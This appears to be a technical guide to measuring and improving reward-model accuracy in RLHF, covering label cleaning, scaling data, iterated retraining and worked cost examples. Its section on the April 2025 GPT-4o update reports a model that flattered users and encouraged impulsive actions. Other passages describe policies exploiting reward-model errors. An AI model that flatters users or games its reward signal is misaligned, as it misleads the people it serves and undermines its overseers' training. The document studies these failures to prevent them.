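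On-policy accuracy gives an earlier warning. By 16 nats it has fallen by 6 points, or about two standard errors, while the win rate is still rising. This drop is a reason to evaluate more often and read the highest-scoring responses, but not to stop yet, since a reward model that is right 62% of the time can still improve a policy. The gap between the two reward models is also widening by then, but the second model shares some of the errors that the policy is exploiting, since its score never falls.

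At 25 nats the win rate drops from 72% to 68%, which is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. At 36 nats it drops to 60%. The total fall from the peak is now about four standard errors, so the team should stop the run and return to the checkpoint at 16 nats. That checkpoint beat the one at 9 nats by 6 points, about two standard errors. It isn't clearly better than the one at 25 nats, but it has moved less, so it has had less opportunity to develop flaws that the annotators missed.

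The highest of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate, so the team should measure the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts before reporting a win rate. To keep improving the policy after this checkpoint, the team would have to change the reward model or its data. The whole process takes 5,500 labels, about 0.4% as many as the comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2. A team with fewer labels can run the human comparisons at every checkpoint and label on-policy pairs only at the first, middle and last.

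### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had passed most of OpenAI's checks and was rolled out on 24 and 25 April, but by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May.

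OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally did well in offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour. In small A/B tests, where some users get the new model and others the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the update because of the positive evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' impressions.

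The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and give more weight to hands-on testing.

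The A/B tests were a weaker check than they appeared because their metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. If users tend to reward agreement, training will make the model more agreeable and the test will show this as an improvement. A split-half test has the same weakness when its two reward models share a bias, although in the A/B tests the second judge was a group of real people.

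OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o case, which is often cited as an example of reward hacking, don't establish that a reward model was inaccurate. They include no held-out accuracy, reward curves or KL values. A reward model could have predicted thumbs-up ratings very accurately and still have pushed GPT-4o towards flattery, because an answer can get a thumbs-up in the moment without being good. In that case, higher held-out accuracy on the ratings would have made the problem worse. The accounts also don't separate the effect of the new signal from that of the other changes, since OpenAI published no results from training with each one removed.

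## Choosing between retraining, new data, cleaner labels and no change

There appears to be no published accuracy threshold below which every team should retrain its reward model. It is hard to see how one could be useful, because the same model can score eight points higher or lower depending on how many pairs of nearly equal responses the test set contains. A team can instead look at held-out accuracy alongside other measurements and ask what would cause that combination of results.

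### From readings to remedies

The table is for a team that has recomputed training accuracy with the finished model, measured how often two annotators agree, and labelled some new pairs of responses from the current policy.

| Readings | Likely cause | Check first | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy far above held-out accuracy | Overfitting | Do earlier checkpoints score better on held-out pairs? | Retrain with fewer passes or softer labels; collect more pairs if that fails |
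| Both low, but near the agreement ceiling | Noisy labels or very close pairs | Do many annotators split evenly on the same pairs? | Relabel, or write clearer instructions |
| Both low and well below the ceiling | A bug, poor settings or a weak base model | Can the model fit 200 pairs perfectly? | Fix the training, then try another base model |
| Held-out accuracy steady, fresh on-policy accuracy falling | The policy has moved away from the training pairs | Do annotators still agree as often on the new pairs? | Optimise less for now; collect on-policy pairs and retrain |
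| Both steady, but people like the policy less | A flaw that all its responses share, or labels that reward the wrong thing | How do its responses compare with the starting policy's? | Return to an earlier checkpoint; change the instructions, then relabel or collect |
| Accuracy good, but the policy barely improves | Low reward variance or too strong a KL penalty | How widely do scores spread over the policy's responses? | Adjust the policy training; change the reward model only if the spread is small |

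To tell whether noisy labels or a weak model is limiting held-out accuracy, a team needs to know the agreement ceiling, which is the highest accuracy any model could reach against those labels. Usually it knows only a range. On news summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, and labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. That second rate is consistent with a ceiling anywhere from 67% to 79%, so the model may have been almost at its limit or about twelve points below it. Collecting many labels for each of a few hundred pairs narrows the range and costs far less than buying a large dataset because of a wrong diagnosis.

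If a reward model can't fit 200 pairs even after many passes, the team should look for a bug before it buys new data or labels. The software might be cutting off the part of the conversation where the two responses differ, or the learning rate might be close to zero.

When accuracy falls only on the policy's new responses, the usual remedy is to label some of them. Wang and colleagues, in the *Secrets of RLHF* report, tried to avoid new labels. They noticed that a reward model separates responses less clearly as the policy changes. Their method, MetaRM, samples unlabelled responses from the current policy and takes a trial step in the reward model's parameters that spreads the responses' scores apart. It then computes the ordinary loss on the old labelled pairs at that trial point and uses the result to update the original parameters. In the best round on Anthropic's helpfulness data, people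 preferred the resulting policy in 67% of comparisons and a policy trained with ordinary PPO in 5%. MetaRM uses no information about which of the new responses is better, so it can't be relied on to correct a reward model that has started to favour the wrong ones.

If on-policy accuracy doesn't fall but people like the policy less, the problem may be the labels. Collecting more pairs under bad instructions would only train the reward model to fit the wrong standard more closely. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarisation project in which labellers gave high marks to summaries the researchers thought fairly poor. For their own project, they wrote detailed instructions, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and kept monitoring agreement. Their labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

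### What more data and larger models buy

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how accuracy grew with scale by training reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data added about 1.1 points of validation accuracy, and doubling the model size added about 1.8. If those rates hold, a gain of $g$ points takes $2^{g/1.1}$ times the data or $2^{g/1.8}$ times the parameters.

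| Gain wanted | Data needed | Or model size needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 points | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 3 points | 6.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 5 points | 23 times | 6.9 times |

A team with 64,000 comparisons would need about 360,000 more to gain three points of accuracy. This estimate uses the rate of improvement measured on one summarisation task in 2020, and that rate must fall as accuracy nears its ceiling. The formula Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data gives a similar rate, at most about one point per doubling of the data.

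*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent numbers on model size, from reward models of several sizes trained on the same 26 million curated pairs. The scores are averages over seven public benchmarks, and the last column shows each gain divided by the number of doublings in nominal size.

| Base models | Average score | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 1.7B | 70.9 to 75.2 | 2.9 |
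| Qwen3, 1.7B to 4B | 75.2 to 77.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3, 4B to 8B | 77.8 to 79.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama, 1B to 3B | 72.3 to 77.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama, 3B to 8B | 77.1 to 85.8 | 6.1 |

The Qwen3 slope is close to the historical one but shrinks as the models grow. The last row reflects a change in Llama version as well as size, because the 8B model comes from Llama 3.1 and the smaller two from Llama 3.2. The two 8B models differ by 6.5 points with the same training data, so changing the base model's family can matter more than doubling its size. Some of the benchmarks are harder than choosing between two responses, so these gains don't translate directly into points on a team's own held-out set.

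Recent evidence suggests that whether more data helps depends heavily on its quality. Using an early version of their dataset, Liu, Zeng and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs and got a reward model no better than the one they started from. With curated pairs, scores kept rising as the dataset grew.

Teams mostly want accuracy for the sake of a better policy, and there the returns to data look slow as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a law for the best gain in gold reward that a policy can achieve with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats. Up to a constant factor, it is

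$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min\{\log(pM),\,K\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If the team is optimising less than its data would support, more data won't help much, and if it is already past that point, more optimisation won't either. Doubling the data raises $\log(pM)$ by $\log 2$, so it supports only about 0.7 nats of extra KL divergence. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise the achievable gain by about 3% if $p$ were 1, and by about 8% if it were one in a thousand.

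To test the law, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs and trained much smaller reward models on them. The predicted dependence on $M$ explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The researchers used best-of-n sampling and reweighted existing samples, but did not train a policy. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results are only weak evidence about the effect of adding pairs to old prompts.

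A larger reward model may do more to improve the policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against generative reward models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each doubling of reward model size was associated with a gain in policy quality of about 136 Elo points for reward models that answered directly and 116 for those that reasoned first. On the usual Elo scale, a 136-point lead means winning 69% of comparisons. These figures come from a line fitted to 16 configurations, but the 8B reasoning model produced a better policy than the 14B one.

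A team can estimate how much accuracy it gains from each doubling of its data by training reward models on random fractions of its pairs, split by prompt. The fractions need to differ greatly in size, because small differences in accuracy take many test pairs to detect. If two reward models disagree on 20% of pairs, detecting a 1.1-point difference, the historical gain from one doubling, takes about 13,000 test pairs. Comparing a model trained on an eighth of the data with one trained on all of it covers three doublings. At the historical rate, the difference would be about 3.3 points, which takes about 1,400 test pairs to detect. If accuracy hardly rises over those three doublings, buying enough data for a fourth is unlikely to help.

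### Finding bad labels

The method that Wang and colleagues use to find bad labels needs no new annotation. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair they averaged the gap between the preferred and the rejected response:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big[r_m(\text{preferred}) - r_m(\text{rejected})\big].$$

They call this average the preference strength. A strongly negative value means that the models score the rejected response much higher on average, even though they were trained to score the other one higher. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, about a quarter of the training pairs had a preference strength below zero.

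Three examples show what a pair's strength measures. When a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, the annotator chose a response that only remarked that it was a tough question over a paragraph of sensible advice, and the pair's strength was −5.86. Two nearly identical questions about what kind of running plan the user wanted had a strength of 0.003. A pair in which one response refused to reveal a singer's home address and the other offered an address had a strength of 9.16.

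To find out what a reward model learns from each kind of preference pair, one study sorted the training set by preference strength, split it into ten equal groups, and trained a new reward model on each group alone.

| Group | Validation accuracy after training on it | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Worse than chance | Relabel, or flip the labels |
| Next 20% | About 50% | Soften the labels, or drop the pairs |
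| Remaining 60% | Clearly better than chance | Keep |

Flipping the labels in the lowest two groups made them useful for training. If only 16.4% of the labels in the lowest-strength 5% of a dataset are right, as GPT-4's check of the validation pairs suggested, flipping them all would lower the overall share of wrong labels by about 3.4 points. Flipping the labels of pairs with a strength near zero would barely change that share, because about half of those labels were already right.

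The strongest tenth of pairs wasn't the best group to train on alone. Training loss fell quickly while validation loss rose, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model learning superficial patterns. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability slightly below 1, helped.

Cleaning the labels improved the policy on harmful prompts but not on helpfulness prompts. Wang and colleagues flipped the 10% of labels with the lowest strength, trained a policy with PPO, and had GPT-4 compare it with a policy from the uncleaned data. The cleaned version won 66% of comparisons and lost 10% on harmful prompts, but won and lost 20% each on helpfulness prompts. They suspect that the harmlessness labels were noisier, and that the two goals may conflict during training.

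The method has two weaknesses that a team can reduce. All ten models were trained on the pairs they scored, so a model that had memorised a wrong label would not flag it. A team can avoid this by splitting the data into five parts by prompt, training on four and scoring the fifth. The models also learn the majority's preferences, so the method could easily flag a real but unusual preference as a mistake, such as a user's choice of a refusal or a very short answer. Before flipping thousands of labels, a team should have people review a couple of hundred of the flagged pairs without seeing the original choice.

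### Filtering by the size of the gap

*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) describes a filter that needs less compute because it uses only one initial reward model. That model scores every training pair, and a new reward model is trained on the pairs with the largest preference difference, $|r(y_1)-r(y_2)|$.

Because this filter uses the absolute value of the gap, it drops close calls whatever their labels and keeps pairs where the model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one. It would keep a pair with a gap of −5, which the signed measure of Wang and colleagues would rank among the most likely to be mislabeled.

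The experiments used Anthropic's data and three base models. GPT-4 compared each trained policy's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table gives the policies' win rates. For both random and filtered data, it uses the best result over several subset sizes.

| Base model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
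| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

For Mistral, discarding 40% of the pairs at random raised the win rate by 4.5 points, which gives some idea of how much chance affects a single run. The filter raised it by 5 to 11 points compared with using all the pairs, so the two larger gains are fairly convincing.

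Held-out accuracy hardly changed in these experiments, so a team that judged the filter by accuracy would have rejected it. Lin and colleagues did find a rise in what they call calibrated accuracy, the average probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice. A higher average with the same accuracy means wider gaps between the scores of the two responses, which could also be overconfidence. Wider gaps raise the reward variance and weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, so part of the policies' improvement may come from the scale of the scores. Rescaling the unfiltered model's scores to the same spread would be a simple way to test this.

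The theory behind the filter supports it less well than the experiments do. Lin and colleagues argue that a single label misrepresents the true preference least when the gap is large. Under their definitions, the squared error for one pair is $(1-p)^2d^2$, where $d$ is the gap and $p=\sigma(d)$. This error is zero when the gap is zero, largest at a gap of about 1.3, and small again for wide gaps. Very close pairs therefore do little harm by this measure, so the argument doesn't justify removing them.

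Filtering out too many pairs also hurts performance. On Anthropic's data, the best trade-off was to keep roughly half the pairs, and Lin and colleagues think the reward model learned too simple a version of the preferences from smaller sets. Similarly, *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that in DPO, pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest gave the lowest training loss, but policies trained on less extreme pairs performed better.

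### Paying for better labels

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators compared each pair of responses on a six-step scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better. The researchers averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. With four annotators per pair, this comes to about six labels for every pair kept.

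Agreement, measured by weighted kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of that rise is automatic, since removing pairs that people disagree about always raises agreement among the rest. The trained models' scores are better evidence. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on only 6,766 of these pairs scored 92.7 on RewardBench. The best version, first trained on helpfulness ratings of individual responses, scored 94.1, the highest at the time.

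Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also cite earlier results for Llama 3 70B on RewardBench's hard chat questions. The model scored at or below 60% when trained on any of three older datasets, including Anthropic's, and above 80% when trained on HelpSteer2, the dataset of ratings that the new comparisons complement. A 20-point difference is far larger than any plausible increase in the amount of data would produce at the historical slope. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so label quality can't explain the whole difference.

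The labeling method matters as well as the number of labelers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared three ways of having the same annotators check similar sets of pairs, starting from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0.

| What the annotators worked with | Score after retraining |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and of what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
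| Also search engines, language models and a strict protocol | 74.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could be noise, but the last is unlikely to be. In a separate test, cleaning the data with language models without human guidance added only 0.1 points, while human curation added 2.3. A team that plans to relabel should therefore pay for time and tools for each pair before paying for more pairs.

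They also used the reward model's mistakes to choose which pairs to label. For each checked pair that the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from an unlabelled pool. For pairs it got right, they retrieved fewer as its confidence rose, and only one at 90% confidence. A team can do the same with its development set, but it has to keep the final test set out of this process.

Existing labels sometimes contain unused information. HelpSteer2-Preference records how strongly annotators preferred one response over the other, as 1, 2 or 3. Multiplying each pair's loss by that number raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7 without new labels.

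### Keeping the filter away from the test set

Test labels are as noisy as training labels, but cleaning them with the same models inflates accuracy, because the models flag labels that contradict their predictions. Suppose a reward model gets 680 of 1,000 test pairs right, or 68%. Ten sister models flag the 200 pairs with the lowest preference strength, and the reward model got only 10 of those right. Deleting the flagged pairs raises its accuracy to 84% (670 of 800), and flipping their labels raises it to 86% (860 of 1,000), even though the reward model hasn't changed.

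An uncleaned test set can mislead in the other direction. Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained on uncleaned data had the highest accuracy on the original validation labels, which they attributed to overfitting the noise. They therefore used three versions of the validation set: one with the original labels, one with GPT-4's labels, and one with only the pairs where the two agreed. The models trained on cleaned data were steadier across all three.

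The safest approach is to have people relabel the test pairs without seeing any scores or the original choice. If that's too expensive, a language model from another family can relabel them. The team should relabel all of the pairs or a random sample. Rechecking only the pairs that the reward model got wrong can only raise its accuracy, because it misses the pairs where the model matched a wrong label. The team should also score the old and new reward models on the same version of the set. A set made only of pairs on which two sources agree is easier than the original, so its percentages are useful only for comparing models.

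### A worked case

The numbers in this case are invented. A team has trained a reward model for a chat assistant and is partway through optimising a policy against it.

| Reading | Value |
|---|---|
| Training accuracy, 60,000 pairs | 72% |
| Held-out accuracy, 2,000 pairs | 69% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 74% |
| On-policy accuracy at the start, 500 pairs | 68% |
| On-policy accuracy now, 500 pairs | 61% |
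| Annotator agreement on the newest pairs | 73% |
| Human win rate against the starting policy, previous checkpoint | 64% |
| Human win rate against the starting policy, now | 61% |

Training and held-out accuracy are close, so the reward model isn't badly overfitted. An agreement rate of 74% puts the ceiling on accuracy between 74% and 85%, so label noise doesn't explain why accuracy is only 69%. On-policy accuracy stands out because it has fallen by 7 points, or 2.3 standard errors. Annotators agree about as often as before, so the new pairs probably aren't much harder. The drop in win rate is only about one standard error, which is weak evidence by itself. Together, these results are consistent with the policy having moved away from the reward model's training pairs.

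At \$4 a label, the options look like this.

| Option | Cost | What it would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the same pairs | \$1,000 | Very little |
| Double the old data | \$240,000 | Add about a point on the old kind of response |
| Get two more labels for the 6,000 most suspicious pairs | \$48,000 | Help on the old kind of response |
| Collect 10,000 on-policy pairs and retrain | \$50,000, with staff time | Address the reading that changed |

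Only the last option fits the readings, and the team thinks it has an even chance of working. If the team collects the pairs and they don't help, it has wasted \$50,000. If it leaves the reward model alone when new pairs would have fixed it, it pays for another policy run and another round of human evaluation with nothing to show for them, and it loses a month. It puts that cost at \$150,000. Collecting is the better bet if the chance $q$ that it works satisfies

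$$q \times 150{,}000 > (1-q)\times 50{,}000,$$

which means any $q$ above 25%. At 50%, the expected cost of a wrong call is \$25,000 if the team collects and \$75,000 if it does nothing.

A pilot could do slightly better. For \$7,000, the team can label 1,500 more on-policy pairs, train on 1,000 of them, and combine the other 500 with the newest 500 of its existing test pairs. If the old and new reward models disagree on a fifth of those 1,000 test pairs, the paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gain. The expected cost, including the pilot and its possible errors, is about \$23,000, and the pilot's pairs count towards the full 10,000 if the team goes ahead. A team that was already 70% sure should skip the pilot, because even a disappointing result would leave it about 32% sure, which is still above the break-even point.

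Here the team returns the policy to the previous checkpoint while it runs the pilot. The old reward model gets 610 of the 1,000 test pairs right and the new one gets 655. Only the new model is right on 130 pairs and only the old model is right on 85, so McNemar's statistic is $44^2/215 = 9.0$, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. On the original held-out set, the old model scores 69% and the new one 68.6%, too close to distinguish. From held-out accuracy alone, the team would have had no reason to act before or after the pilot. It buys the remaining 8,500 pairs because of the improvement on the test pairs.

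If the pilot had shown no gain, the team would have kept the old reward model and the earlier checkpoint, and used a stronger KL penalty in the next run. The dollar figures leave out any harm to users from releasing a worse policy. If that risk is serious, a missed problem costs more than \$150,000, and the team should collect new data on weaker evidence.

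## Retraining in rounds and comparing accuracy across them

Retraining a reward model on the current policy's responses solves the problem only for a while. The next policy trains against the new reward model and moves away from its training pairs in turn. Teams that keep improving a model therefore repeat the process in rounds:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the latest policy.
2. Have annotators label them, and hold back some of the prompts for testing.
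3. Add the other new pairs to the old training data.
4. Train a new reward model on the combined data.
5. Score the old and new reward models on the same test pairs.
6. Train a policy against the new reward model, starting from either the original instruction-following model or the latest policy.

The latest policy is a useful source of pairs because it has learned to write responses that score highly. Reward models usually have little training data at the top of their score range, and Bai and colleagues blamed this shortage for the poor calibration and exploitable errors they found there. However, policy training makes responses less varied, so the new pairs become less varied too. Bai and colleagues partly avoided this by collecting responses from several checkpoints and several rounds at once. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues took the two responses in each pair from different model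 variants and varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the wording is.

### Weekly retraining at Anthropic and Meta

In the last phase of their 2022 project at Anthropic, Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, they added the new comparisons to the existing ones, trained new reward models on the combined data, and used those reward models to train new policies. They collected 22,000 helpfulness comparisons in this phase and no harmlessness data.

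Meta also worked in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2's chat model. Touvron and colleagues explain that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade if it isn't trained on the new kind of response the policy produces. They therefore collected preferences on responses from the latest chat models before each new round of tuning. They also kept public preference datasets in the training data because these did no visible harm and might make reward hacking harder.

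The third version of Llama 2 got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta had trained it on only the best-scoring responses from the second version. After that, Meta also included the best responses from all earlier rounds. Touvron and colleagues say this helped considerably, but they give no figures. Better preference data for the reward model wouldn't necessarily have prevented the regression, because the problem was in the policy's training data.

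Both teams retrained on a schedule instead of waiting for accuracy to fall by a set amount. A team that wants accuracy to trigger retraining still needs fresh labels every week to measure it, but far fewer than a full round requires. If a check takes 500 pairs and a full round takes 10,000, skipping a round saves 9,500 labels. However, a drop must reach about 8 points before a comparison between two separate sets of 500 pairs has an 80% chance of detecting it, so a slower decline could go unnoticed for several rounds.

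### Why accuracy can fall as the policy improves

The table sets the three accuracies of Bai and colleagues' final reward model, mentioned earlier, beside the amount of data from each source.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons collected | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 70% |
| RLHF policies | 22,000 | 67% |

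All three accuracies come from one reward model, so the drop can't be due to the model getting worse over time. Bai and colleagues take the drop as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart. They suggest two further reasons for lower accuracy on high-quality pairs: the training data contain fewer of them, and the two responses in a pair tend to have similar scores. Having fewer comparisons may explain part of the drop to 67%, but not the drop to 70%, because the second source supplied the most data.

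Accuracy can fall from 74% to 67% while the errors stay the same size if the spread in quality shrinks by 37%. Under the earlier formula for normally distributed quality and errors, and with correct labels, the spread in quality is 0.94 times the spread of the errors at 74% accuracy and 0.59 times at 67%.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from Anthropic's weekly updates to the earlier ones, even though accuracy on the newest pairs had declined. A team that recorded only that accuracy could easily see a similar decline and conclude, perhaps wrongly, that its reward models were deteriorating.

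### A frozen test set and a fresh one

To separate changes in the reward model from changes in the pairs, a team can keep two test sets: a frozen set from the first round and a fresh set from the latest policy. After retraining, the team measures the accuracy of the old and new reward models on both sets. In this invented example, the frozen set has 2,000 pairs and the fresh set has 1,000.

| | Frozen set | Fresh set |
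|---|---|---|
| Old reward model | 72% | 62% |
| New reward model | 71% | 67% |

On the fresh set, the new reward model gets 50 more pairs right than the old one. If only the new model is right on 125 pairs and only the old one on 75, McNemar's statistic is $49^2/200 = 12.0$, so the gain is clearly significant. On the frozen set, the new model gets 20 fewer pairs right. If only the new model is right on 140 pairs and only the old one on 160, the statistic is 1.2, so this loss could easily be chance. If the team had tested each model only on pairs from its own round, it would have compared 72% with 67% and concluded that retraining had lowered accuracy by five points.

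The table also helps explain why the old reward model is ten points less accurate on the fresh set than on the frozen one. Retraining recovered five points on the fresh set without improving accuracy on the frozen set, so about half of the drop came from the old model's unfamiliarity with the new responses. The other half may remain because the fresh pairs are closer in quality, or because the team has too few new training pairs. If annotators agree with each other as often on the fresh pairs as on the frozen ones, too little data is the more likely reason.

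If the new reward model had been clearly worse on the frozen set, the team could have trained again with a larger share of old pairs. This matters most if the policy still gives responses like the old ones to some prompts. If the two models had scored the same on the fresh set, the reward model would have learned little from the new pairs, and the team should check the labels on those pairs before buying more.

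Each fresh set is worth keeping when the next round begins. After a few rounds, the team has a table of accuracies with one row for each reward model and one column for each round's pairs. Anthropic's three accuracies would be the bottom row, and the rows above, for the earlier reward models, would show how much each retraining had helped.

Meta instead combined the test pairs from all its batches. Adding a new batch changes the mix of pairs in such a set, so reward models from different weeks are comparable only on the same collection of batches.

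Annotators can also change between rounds. Bai and colleagues warn that their group of crowdworkers changed during the project and that its quality probably improved. A team can check for this by having its current annotators relabel a few hundred frozen pairs each round without seeing the original labels. If they disagree with those labels more often than the original annotators disagreed with each other, the labeling standard has probably shifted.

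The fresh set is also biased against the old reward model. The policy that wrote the responses had trained against that model and learned to exploit its errors, so the set contains unusually many responses that the old model overrates. No policy has yet trained against the new model, so its 67% is an optimistic estimate of its accuracy midway through the next policy run, and its five-point lead will probably shrink.

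### The comparison with equal amounts of data

Bai and colleagues' first comparison between weekly updates and a single round was not a fair test, because the weekly-update policy was trained using about 20% more preference data and better settings. Its reward model could also process conversations twice as long.

They therefore ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's responses, and another on the same number of comparisons, with about 15,000 from each of the three sources. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, using identical settings, and had crowdworkers compare checkpoints from the two runs. The crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data reward model.

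Replacing two-thirds of the old pairs with newer ones improved the policy without increasing the total number of pairs. This is good evidence for spreading a fixed labelling budget over several rounds. It doesn't show how much the RLHF policies' own responses contributed, because another third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling. The runs also used different prompts for policy training, since the researchers took many of them from each run's own comparisons. And if the crowdworkers did improve over time, the mixed data would have had better labels as well as better responses.

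### Four simulated rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human annotators, whose labels are too expensive for an experiment repeated with many variations. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model labelled the pairs, and a new reward model was trained on them. PPO then ran for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty, so that any overoptimisation would show. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. Most versions of the experiment ran with eight random seeds.

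In the first round, the policy's gold reward collapsed below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200 nats. The researchers then tried training each new reward model on all the pairs collected so far and restarting the policy from the original model each time. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank with every round, and the policy reached a higher gold reward at a given KL divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

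The average rewards make the later reward models look slightly better than they were. Averages can miss differences among the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on the policy. In every round, the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards came closer together at first, then moved apart at high KL divergence, most rapidly in the first round.

The researchers tested several ways to carry data and models over from one round to the next.

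| Decision in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest pairs only; a sample of fixed size from all rounds; all pairs | All pairs worked best, and the sample was slightly better than the latest pairs |
| Reward model | Latest; average score of all rounds' models; their lowest score; a model with averaged parameters | Little difference between the latest model and the two averages at 70 million parameters; the average and lowest scores improved greatly at 160 million |
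| Start of policy training | Latest policy; a point between its start and end; the original model | The original model was the most robust |

Training on all the pairs has an advantage because, by the fourth round, it gives the reward model four times as much data as either alternative. The fixed-size sample is the closest match to Anthropic's equal-data comparison. Its small advantage over the latest pairs suggests that mixing rounds helps a little on its own and that most of the benefit of keeping old pairs comes from having more data.

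The advantage of using all the pairs was clearest between 50 and 200 nats, but Anthropic's policies typically stayed below 100, so a team that keeps its policy close to its starting point may gain less. The plateau after three rounds may also not occur in a real product, because the simulated annotator's preferences never changed, while real users bring new tasks and real annotators revise their standards.

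The policy's starting point made a large difference. Policies that continued from the previous round kept the flaws they had learned and gave less varied responses. After such a policy had overoptimised again in the second round, its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that started from a point between the previous round's first and last parameters improved steadily on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Restarting from the original model discards the earlier policy training, which wastes computing time and limits how far the policy can be optimised, but it lets the policy learn afresh from the best reward model available. Bai and colleagues also restarted in every round.

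### Spreading the scores apart

New labels are the slowest and most expensive part of a round, so researchers have looked for ways to adapt a reward model using only the policy's unlabelled responses. One is MetaRM, the method described earlier that takes a trial step to spread the new responses' scores apart before learning from the old labelled pairs. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, and again in a later conference paper, *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, measure the spread of the scores for $k$ responses to one prompt with

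$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_i - r_j|\big),$$

where $r_i$ is the score of response $i$. The trial step raises $J$. To a first approximation, the method favours parameters at which learning from the labelled pairs also spreads the new scores apart.

The method assumes that wider score gaps between the new responses are more accurate. For two responses, $J$ rises from 0.27 to 0.44 as the gap grows from 0.2 to 2, whichever response scores higher. The narrow gaps that the method is meant to widen may also be correct, because the policy's responses may have become more alike.

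Dou and colleagues repeated the procedure for several rounds, using the same labelled pairs each time. People compared each round's policy with the supervised starting model on 100 prompts per task. The table gives each policy's wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% won, 20% lost | 44% won, 17% lost | 54% won, 30% lost |
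| 2 | 63% won, 9% lost | 65% won, 8% lost | 57% won, 31% lost |
| 3 | 72% won, 6% lost | 69% won, 2% lost | 63% won, 22% lost |
| 4 | 68% won, 5% lost | 65% won, 12% lost | 77% won, 16% lost |
| 5 | | | 69% won, 19% lost |

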